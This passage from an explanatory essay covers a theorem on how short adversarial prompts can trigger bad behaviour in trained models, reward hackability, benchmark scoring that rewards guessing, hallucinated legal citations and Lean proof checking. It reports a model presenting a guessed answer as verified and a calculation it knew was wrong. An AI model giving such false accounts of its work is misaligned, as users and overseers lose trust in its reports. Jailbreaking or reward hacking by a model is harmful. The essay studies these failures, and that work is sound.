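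Training may also help the attacker. In tests on Meta's Llama 2 models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times higher in a model trained on human feedback than in the base model. They conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct from good behaviour, and so easier to trigger. If training cut the rate of bad behaviour from 1% to 0.01% but also doubled β, the formula would give a shorter prompt than before.

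Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so the researchers used a stand-in. They trained a copy of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model to show an undesirable behaviour, sampled sentences from it and fed them to the original model. The original took on the behaviour after roughly three sentences, close to the theoretical prediction. The tested behaviours were a lack of agreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are quite different from giving detailed help with a weapon.

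The theorem assumes α is above zero, so it doesn't apply to training that removes a behaviour completely. It also assumes that the two components remain distinguishable however long the prompt gets, and that the bad component stays bad whatever the prompt contains. Wolf and colleagues score only the model's next sentence, and a model that begins to comply could still give a wrong or useless recipe.

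The theorem's main limitation is that it applies only to a model on its own, with fixed weights. It doesn't cover classifiers that read the prompt or the answer, or account suspensions after repeated jailbreak attempts. Wolf and colleagues note that a cap on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail, and recommend methods that control a model while it is running.

The paper does analyse one measure that resembles a filter, in which the system generates several answers and shows only the best-behaved one. Choosing among n answers adds only ln n to the bracket in the formula, so choosing among a hundred lengthens the prompt an attacker needs by no more than cutting α a hundredfold would. But this system must always show one of its answers, whereas a classifier can block all of them. The attacker's prompt also has to be text that a well-behaved speaker would be unlikely to produce,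 which may give a classifier something to detect. The theorem doesn't establish how often a classifier would catch it.

### Why almost every reward can be hacked

In reinforcement learning, the grader's score stands in for what the developer really wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the score a proxy reward and the developer's real aim the true reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

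J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are the average total rewards a policy earns under the two reward functions. The pair of functions is unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms. This proxy is hackable because the robot scores higher for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

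If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen, it is unhackable. The kitchen is worth only as much as one other room, so neglecting it can at worst cancel the value of one room that the proxy counts. Small changes can make an unhackable proxy hackable. For example, a proxy that gives 1 point for every room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the kitchen is worth 3. The robot would then score higher for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning only the kitchen, worth 3.

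The proxy that omits the kitchen is safe when the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but it fails if the robot can also act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else averages 0.5 on both the proxy and true value. A robot that always cleans the kitchen averages 0 on the proxy and 1 in true value, so the worse robot scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. Over all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total. The reason is that a policy's total is a weighted sum:

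J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and F(s, a) measures how often the policy takes that action in that situation. If policies can be randomised, these frequencies can be changed by tiny amounts. When two rewards weigh the frequencies differently, some small change will raise the total for one reward and lower it for the other. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because small changes are possible there too.

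The exception is a finite set of policies, for which Skalse and colleagues state that there is always a useful, unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' frequencies, plotted as points, must not all lie on one line. A set of two policies shows why. If one policy earns more true reward than the other, a proxy can rank them the same way, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, rank them the opposite way, which makes it hackable, or score them equally, which makes it useless.

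A developer choosing between ten finished versions of a model is choosing from a finite set, but the theorem doesn't show that the developer's own grader is one of the safe proxies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the set to the best policy under a repaired reward and one reference policy, and proves that the repaired reward is unhackable for that pair. During training, however, a language model normally picks its words at random, so it is more like the randomising robot.

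*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* calls the definition of hackability particularly strict, and Skalse and colleagues had earlier made much the same point. One misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach either policy. The definition also counts harmless cases. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score badly on its proxy despite the very high true value of what it did, but this is not a realistic outcome of training a robot to wash dishes.

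Skalse and colleagues reply that a strict definition is a useful starting point for theory, and they propose looser ones that would ignore small losses or count how many policies a proxy misranks. They add that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", citing an experiment in which Pan and colleagues tried deliberately imperfect proxies in nine settings and hacking occurred in five. They advise limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking a trained policy before deploying it.

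### Existence and frequency

Kalai and Vempala note that any model that gives every possible sentence some probability, as most do, will sometimes fabricate. They consider this unimportant if the probability of fabrication is tiny, so they set out to bound the rate. Of the results here, only their bound and its 2025 extension give a minimum failure rate, and they apply only to arbitrary facts and calibrated models. The theorems of Xu et al., Wolf et al. and Skalse et al. show that failures exist, but not how often they occur in use. A team deciding whether to wait for a fix or contain the flaw needs to know the failure rate, and knowing only that it is above zero barely helps.

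A proof that a failure exists matters more when someone is searching for that failure. Wolf and colleagues' experiment suggests that successful jailbreak prompts can be short and easy to generate. A proof that some of these prompts still work after training is therefore a good reason to add a limit outside the model, even if ordinary users would almost never write one.

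## Fabrication: training models to say they do not know

The impossibility proofs don't rule out training a model to abstain whenever it doesn't know a fact. Models still guess, as DeepSeek-V3 did about Adam Kalai's birthday. Kalai and colleagues attribute this guessing to how developers score models' answers.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so it scores better on average than abstaining. The same is true of any guess that has some chance of being right. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance.

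Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score below a fair reply that contains a fabrication. On SWE-bench, a coding agent gets zero both for a patch that fails the tests and for reporting that it couldn't find a fix.

Scoring can affect both how a model is trained and which version is released. If a developer uses a right-or-wrong grader in reinforcement learning, a guess sometimes earns a reward and an abstention never does, so the model learns to guess more. Developers also compare versions of a model on public benchmarks, and may release the one that guesses more because it ranks higher. The survey covers only public benchmarks, so it is better evidence for the effect on releases than on training.

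### A penalty that depends on confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for wrong answers. The tester picks a confidence threshold t and states it in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving that answer earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

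This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

With t at 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point. A model that is 70% sure should answer, because it gains 0.4 points on average. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, the same answer loses 2 points on average, and the model should abstain. Setting t to zero removes the penalty and brings back ordinary right-or-wrong grading. (For t at 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

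A team can use the harm an error does to set how confident a model must be before it answers. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, the confidence threshold should be c/(1 + c). For a pub quiz, c might be 1, which gives a threshold of 0.5. For a question about drug doses, c might be 99, which gives 0.99.

The American SAT used to penalize wrong answers, and several Indian entrance exams have done so too. Kalai and colleagues want testers to state how confident a model should be before it answers, and to build this threshold into the benchmarks that developers already care about. A single model can then adjust to each threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a model that often declines to answer scores better under some penalties, and one that guesses more scores better under others. Testers can check whether a model adjusts by asking the same questions at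 several thresholds. At a threshold of 0.9, it should correctly answer more than 90% of the questions it attempts.

### What abstention training has to work with

A developer can use the same rule as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions with known answers, loses points for each wrong answer, and learns to abstain on the kinds of questions it tends to get wrong. This works only if something inside the model distinguishes those questions from the others.

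There is evidence that models carry a signal of whether their answers are correct. Kalai and colleagues cite research from 2022 showing that a model's internal activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes text, help to predict whether its answer is correct. They also reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pre-training, the probability the model gave to an answer closely matched how often such answers were right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, so post-training can damage the signal that a model needs to decide when to abstain.

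Teaching the model the missing facts is a less reliable fix. In an experiment that Kalai and colleagues describe, further training on new facts first lowered the fabrication rate and then raised it.

It can also take less ability for a model to recognise that it doesn't know an answer than to learn the answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply say it doesn't know, whereas a model that has learned a little must judge whether it has learned enough to answer.

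### An early result on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, each with one right answer. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues used it to compare two small OpenAI models, the older o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The first three rows below are their figures, and the last three are the scores per 100 questions when the scoring rule is applied to those figures.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
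|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with t = 0.5 | −51 | −4 |
| Score with t = 0.9 | −651 | −212 |

o4-mini would rank first on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, although it was wrong nearly three times as often as the other model. Deducting more than about 1/24 of a point per wrong answer would reverse the order.

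The newer model was still right on only 46% of the questions it answered, and with t at 0.5 it would have scored better by abstaining on every question. The two models also differ in more than how often they abstain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstention training.

A second test from that period, of what models know without searching, shows a smaller change in the same direction. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the questions, compared with 1.9% for OpenAI's earlier o3. When they answered, GPT-5 was right 64.3% of the time and o3 58.2%. Across all the questions, GPT-5 was wrong on about 31% and o3 on about 41%, though o3 had slightly more right answers.

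### How AA-Omniscience counts fabrication

These models are now old. The most useful figures for current models come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Models must answer from memory.

The benchmark's net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so it runs from −100 to 100. Abstaining costs nothing and a wrong answer costs one point, which is the threshold rule with t at 0.5. Its hallucination rate has a different denominator. It counts wrong answers as a share of all the questions that the model failed to answer correctly:

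hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, in 2026. Comparing them shows how a model can become more accurate and also more prone to fabricate. Their accuracy and hallucination rates come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the other columns are calculated from those rates.

| | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score |
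|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% | 43.4 |
| Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% | 43.4 |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions than Fable 5, with equal increases in right and wrong answers. If a wrong answer does a user as much harm as a right answer does good, that user would have no reason to prefer either model. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, Fable 5 would score higher, at about −133 per 100 questions compared with about −147 for Fable 5.1.

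The hallucination rate can mislead when reported alone. A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30 has a rate of 40%. If its developer then teaches it the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it gets 70 right and the same 20 wrong. Users are better off, but the rate rises to 67%. A model of little use can also have a very low rate. On the Artificial Analysis board of September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. It is a tiny model that presumably declined nearly every question it couldn't answer.

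Reports about Claude Opus 5 gave quite different figures because they measured wrong answers against different totals. Anthropic ran the public part of the benchmark and counted wrong answers as a share of all questions. It found that Opus 5 was right on 11 percentage points more of the questions than Opus 4.8, and wrong on 6 points more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* cites a 14-point rise in the hallucination rate, to 50%, which counts wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly.

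Anthropic's figures imply that, of every 17 additional questions Opus 5 answered, it got about 11 right and 6 wrong. These extra answers are a net benefit if a wrong answer does less than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For a team that needs 90% confidence, the newer model's extra answers made things worse.

### Where the newest models stand

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models had a positive net score when Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 because of its accuracy, but when it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time.

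Google's next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed mainly in how often it was wrong. On an Artificial Analysis leaderboard from early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 56% of questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55%, yet the net score (right answers minus wrong ones) rose from 16 to 33. The share of wrong answers must therefore have fallen from about 40% to 22%. The model knew no more than before, so it had evidently become better at declining to answer when it didn't know. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1.

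In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 ranks first on the resulting *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. This implies that it gets about 12% of questions wrong, roughly half the share that Fable 5.1 got wrong on the earlier and generally easier set. But Fable 5.2 still gives a wrong answer to about 57% of the questions it doesn't get right.

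Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have a hallucination rate (the share of questions answered incorrectly) of 4%, but they answer fewer questions in exchange. Neither has one of the three highest net scores, so neither can have answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly.

Fable 5.2 is the better choice when the penalty for a wrong answer is about equal to the credit for a right one. With a penalty of 9 points, it would score −29 per 100 questions, worse than if it answered none of them. A Gemini 4 model would score above zero with the same penalty if it got more than about 27% of the questions right. Fable 5.2 might do better if its instructions stated the stricter threshold. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to measure this kind of adjustment.

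### Signs that a model has registered its own guess

Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 suggest why abstention training can have such large effects. The company used a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activations at each token into a short description in words. An AI investigator then compared those descriptions with what the model had written. It repeatedly found that when Opus 5 invented facts, its activations represented the content as a fabrication.

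This finding does not show how often the behavior occurs, because the investigator looked only at conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. The tool is also a trained model, and its descriptions can be wrong.

The model's written reasoning gives more direct evidence. In one training exercise, Opus 5 had to work out how a flat pattern would fold into a cube. In its private reasoning, it wrote that the typical answer was B and that "without clearer net, I'll go with B". It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges, as if it had checked. On an accounting question, it calculated $3,300, found that this wasn't among the options, and tried to guess the answer key. It chose $3,600 and presented a calculation for it, though it had already worked out that the calculation did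 not give that result.

Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes and called unsupported confidence in final answers the clearest concerning pattern. Most cases involved mathematics. Answers as misleading as the accounting one made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored from its own everyday use.

In cases like these, the model's reasoning shows that it is guessing but its final answer doesn't, and training can target that omission. A grader could penalize certainty in the answer that the reasoning doesn't support, although a model might learn to avoid the penalty by sounding surer in its reasoning. Training a model to abstain is much harder when nothing in the model marks the claim as doubtful. If the same false date appeared on many of the pages a model learned from, the model may give it as confidently as a true one.

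A model that avoids one kind of overconfidence may still show another. Opus 5 scored close to the maximum on a test of whether it would read the documentation for an unfamiliar command before running it. But people who tried the model before release complained that it made confident, unsupported claims, some based on invented data, and gave "theatrical retractions" when challenged. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of its assessment. According to that review, the draft understated internal measurements of this behavior.

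### The price of abstention

An abstention can prevent a wrong answer, but it can also withhold a right one. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 49 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than o4-mini and only 2 fewer right ones, a small loss for the errors avoided. Opus 4.8 gave 6 fewer wrong answers than Opus 5 and 11 fewer right ones, which many users would consider a poor trade. The models in each pair also differ in knowledge, so these comparisons are only a rough guide. Still, they fit the expectation that abstaining loses few right answers when a model's guesses are nearly always wrong, and more when its guesses are often right.

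Training a model to say it does not know can also hurt the developer commercially. People who ask a question generally want an answer, and a product that declines half the time may lose them to a rival that always gives one. Users notice refusals more easily than the rival's errors, because a fabricated answer looks much like a correct one. The developer can therefore lose users before it gets any credit for being more reliable.

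Leaderboards have changed a little. Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its headline index and dropped three tests, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. One of the dropped tests was MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test and one of the nine that gave no credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis's current test of legal work gives no credit to a document that contains a material fabrication, even if it meets every other requirement.

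Many prominent scores still reward guessing. Artificial Analysis highlighted a record 59.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, another of those nine tests, when it announced its results for Fable 5.1. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few tests that penalise errors will have little effect while hundreds of others don't.

### Incentives or an inherent limit

Kalai and colleagues see persistent fabrication largely as a problem of incentives, and recent figures support this view. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave wrong answers about half as often as its predecessor without answering more questions correctly. On the current version of the benchmark, the hallucination rates of Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2 differ by a factor of about fourteen. A limit shared by all language models would not produce gaps like these. Knowledge seems to follow a different pattern, since Artificial Analysis (2026) finds that larger open-weight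 models tend to be more accurate on the same benchmark.

The argument that fabrication is inherent starts with pre-training. Kalai and Vempala showed that a model that predicts text well can be expected to fabricate even when everything it has read is true. Post-training then has to reduce that tendency without making the model much less useful. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

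Better incentives also leave some errors, because a model can be confident and wrong. A perfectly calibrated model that answers when it is 95% sure will get one in twenty of those answers wrong. To guarantee fewer than one error per thousand answers, its developer would have to set the threshold at 99.9%, and the model would then decline many questions it would have answered correctly. No scoring rule can remove this trade-off without the model gaining more knowledge, either from training or from a source it can consult.

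Some false answers have little to do with missing facts. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three. The developer's remedy was a model that could do the task. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted one.

On this evidence, training can make fabrication rare in short factual answers if users accept that the model will often say it doesn't know. Training can't yet make a model answer every question from memory with near-perfect reliability, so a team that needs this should treat the remaining errors as permanent for its purposes.

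The remaining errors matter more in longer documents. Each question in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience tests one fact, whereas a biography or legal brief may contain a hundred claims. If each claim has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, only about 37% of such documents will contain no false claims.

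## Fabrication: checking the output in law and mathematics

A legal brief with only a 37% chance of containing no false claims is of little use in court. Lawyers and mathematicians who work with language models often assume that the model will sometimes invent things, and check its output before relying on it. This is containment, and the effort it takes depends on who or what does the checking. People do most of it in law, while a program can now do most of it in mathematics.

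### Where errors survive in a legal research tool

A general chatbot without a search tool answers a legal question from what it learned in training. Legal research products instead use retrieval-augmented generation. They search a database of statutes and court decisions for passages that resemble the question, then add the best matches to the model's prompt. The model writes an answer from those passages and cites them.

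Wholly invented cases become less likely, because the model has real ones to work from. Other errors survive:

- The search can return the wrong document. A decision may match the words of the question but come from another state, or a higher court may since have overruled it.
- The model can misdescribe a real case, for example by reporting a losing party's argument as the court's conclusion.
- The model can alter a quotation. It generates quoted words in the same way as any others, and changing "may" to "must" can reverse a rule.

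These errors are harder to spot than an invented case, because the citation leads to a real decision.

LexisNexis, a legal publisher, promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested such promises in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They fixed their questions and scoring plan in advance so they couldn't adjust either to suit the results. They put about 200 legal questions to each product and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The products from LexisNexis and its rival Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4, answering without retrieval, hallucinated 43% of the time.

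Models have improved a great deal since, so these rates are not a guide to current products. In a later experiment, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025), law students carried out six legal tasks with a retrieval-based tool, an OpenAI reasoning model, or no AI. Students with the retrieval tool produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI, while those with the reasoning model produced more. Retrieval-based tools still hallucinate in practice, though. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2026 federal appeal, *United States v. Farris*, as an example.

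### Invented citations in court

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart. The airline argued that the claim came too late. In March 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a reply that relied on several court decisions ChatGPT had invented, including one called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them, and the judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce copies.

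Steven Schwartz, who had done the research, had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and got the answer that it was. This was his only check, and it was worthless because he used the same model that had made the error. He later used ChatGPT to produce the text of the missing decisions, and his colleague filed the results. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge they had falsely named as the author of a decision. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but he objected that the lawyers hadn't checked the citations and had stood by them after others questioned them.

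The programmer Simon Willison guessed at the time that the publicity would teach lawyers not to repeat the mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that assumption naive. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material, and it has grown quickly. The counts below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) and *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), except the latest, which comes from the legal software company Vaquill.

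| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The pace nearly doubled and then levelled off at about five a day. The levelling could be due to better models, more careful lawyers, or a limit on how many cases Charlotin can find and enter. The table also can't show how often lawyers file fabrications, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mostly lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so it omits fabrications that no judge noticed.

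Most of the errors that courts catch are easy to detect. Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* examined 342 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 and found that 91% involved invented cases or citations, which a database search would have exposed. The highest fine was $31,100. Misdescribed cases are probably much more common than this sample suggests, since someone has to read the decision to notice the error.

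American federal courts already required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into the law before signing a filing, and Castel relied on that rule. Some courts now go further. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's rules (the docket number points to Florida) that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. A rule like this makes it necessary to check a model's citations however good the model becomes.

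### When checking cancels the time saved

Whether a lawyer still gains from the tool depends on how long the checks take. Let T₀ be the time a piece of research takes without AI, T₁ the time it takes with AI before any checking, and n the number of citations. Each citation takes c minutes to check, and a share q of them turn out to be bad and take r minutes each to replace. The time saved is:

T₀ − T₁ − n × (c + q × r)

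Suppose that a memo with 20 citations takes six hours to write without AI and one hour with it, before checking. AI then saves the lawyer 300 minutes, or 15 per citation. If each check takes ten minutes, one citation in six is bad, and each replacement takes half an hour, then checking takes 200 minutes and repairs take 100, so the lawyer saves no time overall. These numbers are invented, but lawyers can substitute their own.

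A better model saves limited time while the lawyer still has to check every citation. If training cut the share of bad citations tenfold, to one in sixty, repairs would fall from 100 minutes to 10, but checking would still take 200. If a ten-minute check costs $50 of the lawyer's time and an undetected bad citation costs $10,000 on average, skipping the checks makes sense only when fewer than one citation in 200 is bad. Even then, a court's verification rule may forbid it.

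Ordinary code with access to the decisions can check whether a case exists and whether a quotation matches the original. Charlotin offers an automated reference checker called Pelaikan. Someone still has to read the case to judge whether it supports the argument, which is the slow part. Another language model could do the reading, but it would be a learned filter and would make errors of its own.

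### How Lean stops an invented step

Mathematicians have a better checker in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can verify them. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the language's central design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel is the program that accepts or rejects a proof, and the result doesn't depend on whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

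For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. If a and b are even, there are whole numbers m and n with a = 2m and b = 2n. Then a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is even because m + n is a whole number. At each step, the kernel checks that the rule or earlier theorem cited exists, that its conditions hold, and that it yields exactly the next line.

A model can make the same kinds of error in a Lean proof as in a legal brief, but checking the proof exposes them. If the model cites a theorem that doesn't exist, Lean can't find the name. If it cites a real theorem for more than the theorem establishes, the result doesn't match the next line. A writer can leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry", but a command that lists everything a proof assumes will reveal it. Lean therefore limits fabrication deterministically, provided its kernel has no relevant bug.

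In July 2026, Lean accepted an invalid AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, because of a bug in its kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) reports that the kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. An independent checker, nanoda, also accepted the proof because the version in use had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had fixed a week earlier. Lean's developers posted a fix for the kernel an hour after receiving the bug report.

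Lean users can now also run a proof through four additional checkers, called kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof of its own consistency, which Claude models wrote under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. A false proof would now have to exploit bugs in several separately written programs at once. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to.

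### 722 manuscripts and the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to, or partial progress on, 372 mathematical problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after their release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

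About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). None of the three withdrawn papers had any. On its own, that is weak evidence for Lean, since the three shared a single error and more than half of all the papers had no code. The stronger reason to trust checked proofs is that a wrong sign produces an equation that doesn't follow from the one before it, which Lean would reject. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 14 other proofs in the release needed repairs, which they consider normal in frontier mathematics.

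On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean and would take about 590 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. Two days after the release, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reported that nobody had yet understood the proof.

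People could nevertheless establish within a day that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the Riemann hypothesis as defined in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

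Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads and nanoda took just under 28 minutes on 80. An older version of con-leche didn't support a construction used in the proof, so it failed safely by giving no verdict.

### What Lean leaves to people

Lean can establish that a proof supports a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they intended. Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The code doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and cannot be proved. A formal statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because a valid proof of it will pass every check and readers may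 think the harder problem has been solved.

Some of OpenAI's papers could mislead a careless reader in this way. Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

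How much people have to read depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not the length of the proof. In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis takes two lines and uses definitions that experts have already vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of it the year before, so Alpöge could not have worded the statement to suit his proof. Other statements are much harder to check. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the most important ones.

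A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof published with it is correct. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time, and released a Lean proof with it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. When an AI translates an argument into Lean, it can change the argument until Lean accepts it, so the theorem may be correct while the written proof has a gap.

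Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Like the impossibility theorems about fabrication, this result covers all possible cases, and it is no obstacle when experts have already agreed on a short formal statement. There is a separate dispute over the wording of the Navier-Stokes problem. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems to qualify for a million-dollar prize only through a "controversial loophole". Lean can't check whether the official wording captured the problem mathematicians cared about.

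### Why the costs differ

Until recently, containing fabrication in mathematics took a lot of work, because people had to write the Lean code themselves. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, cites an older estimate of 40 hours per textbook page and puts OpenAI's whole Navier–Stokes formalisation at 17 hours. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. Very large proofs still need unusual hardware. Buzzard ran out of memory on a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and had to borrow a machine with 96 cores.

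The models that invent steps also write the code that exposes them, so progress in AI has made this form of containment much easier. A mathematician who only needs to know that a theorem is true can tolerate a model that fabricates often, since a failed proof only uses up computing time and requires another attempt. Law has no equivalent of the kernel, because no formal language captures whether a decision supports an argument. A brief with twice as many citations takes about twice as long to check, and better models will shorten that work only if they become reliable enough for lawyers to skip some of the checks and courts allow it.

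## Prompt injection: training browser agents and filtering what they read

A browser agent's mistakes often take effect before anyone can check them. In the agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, the model reads pages and clicks and types as the user would, sometimes in accounts where the user is logged in. Any page, email or shared document it reads may contain a prompt injection.

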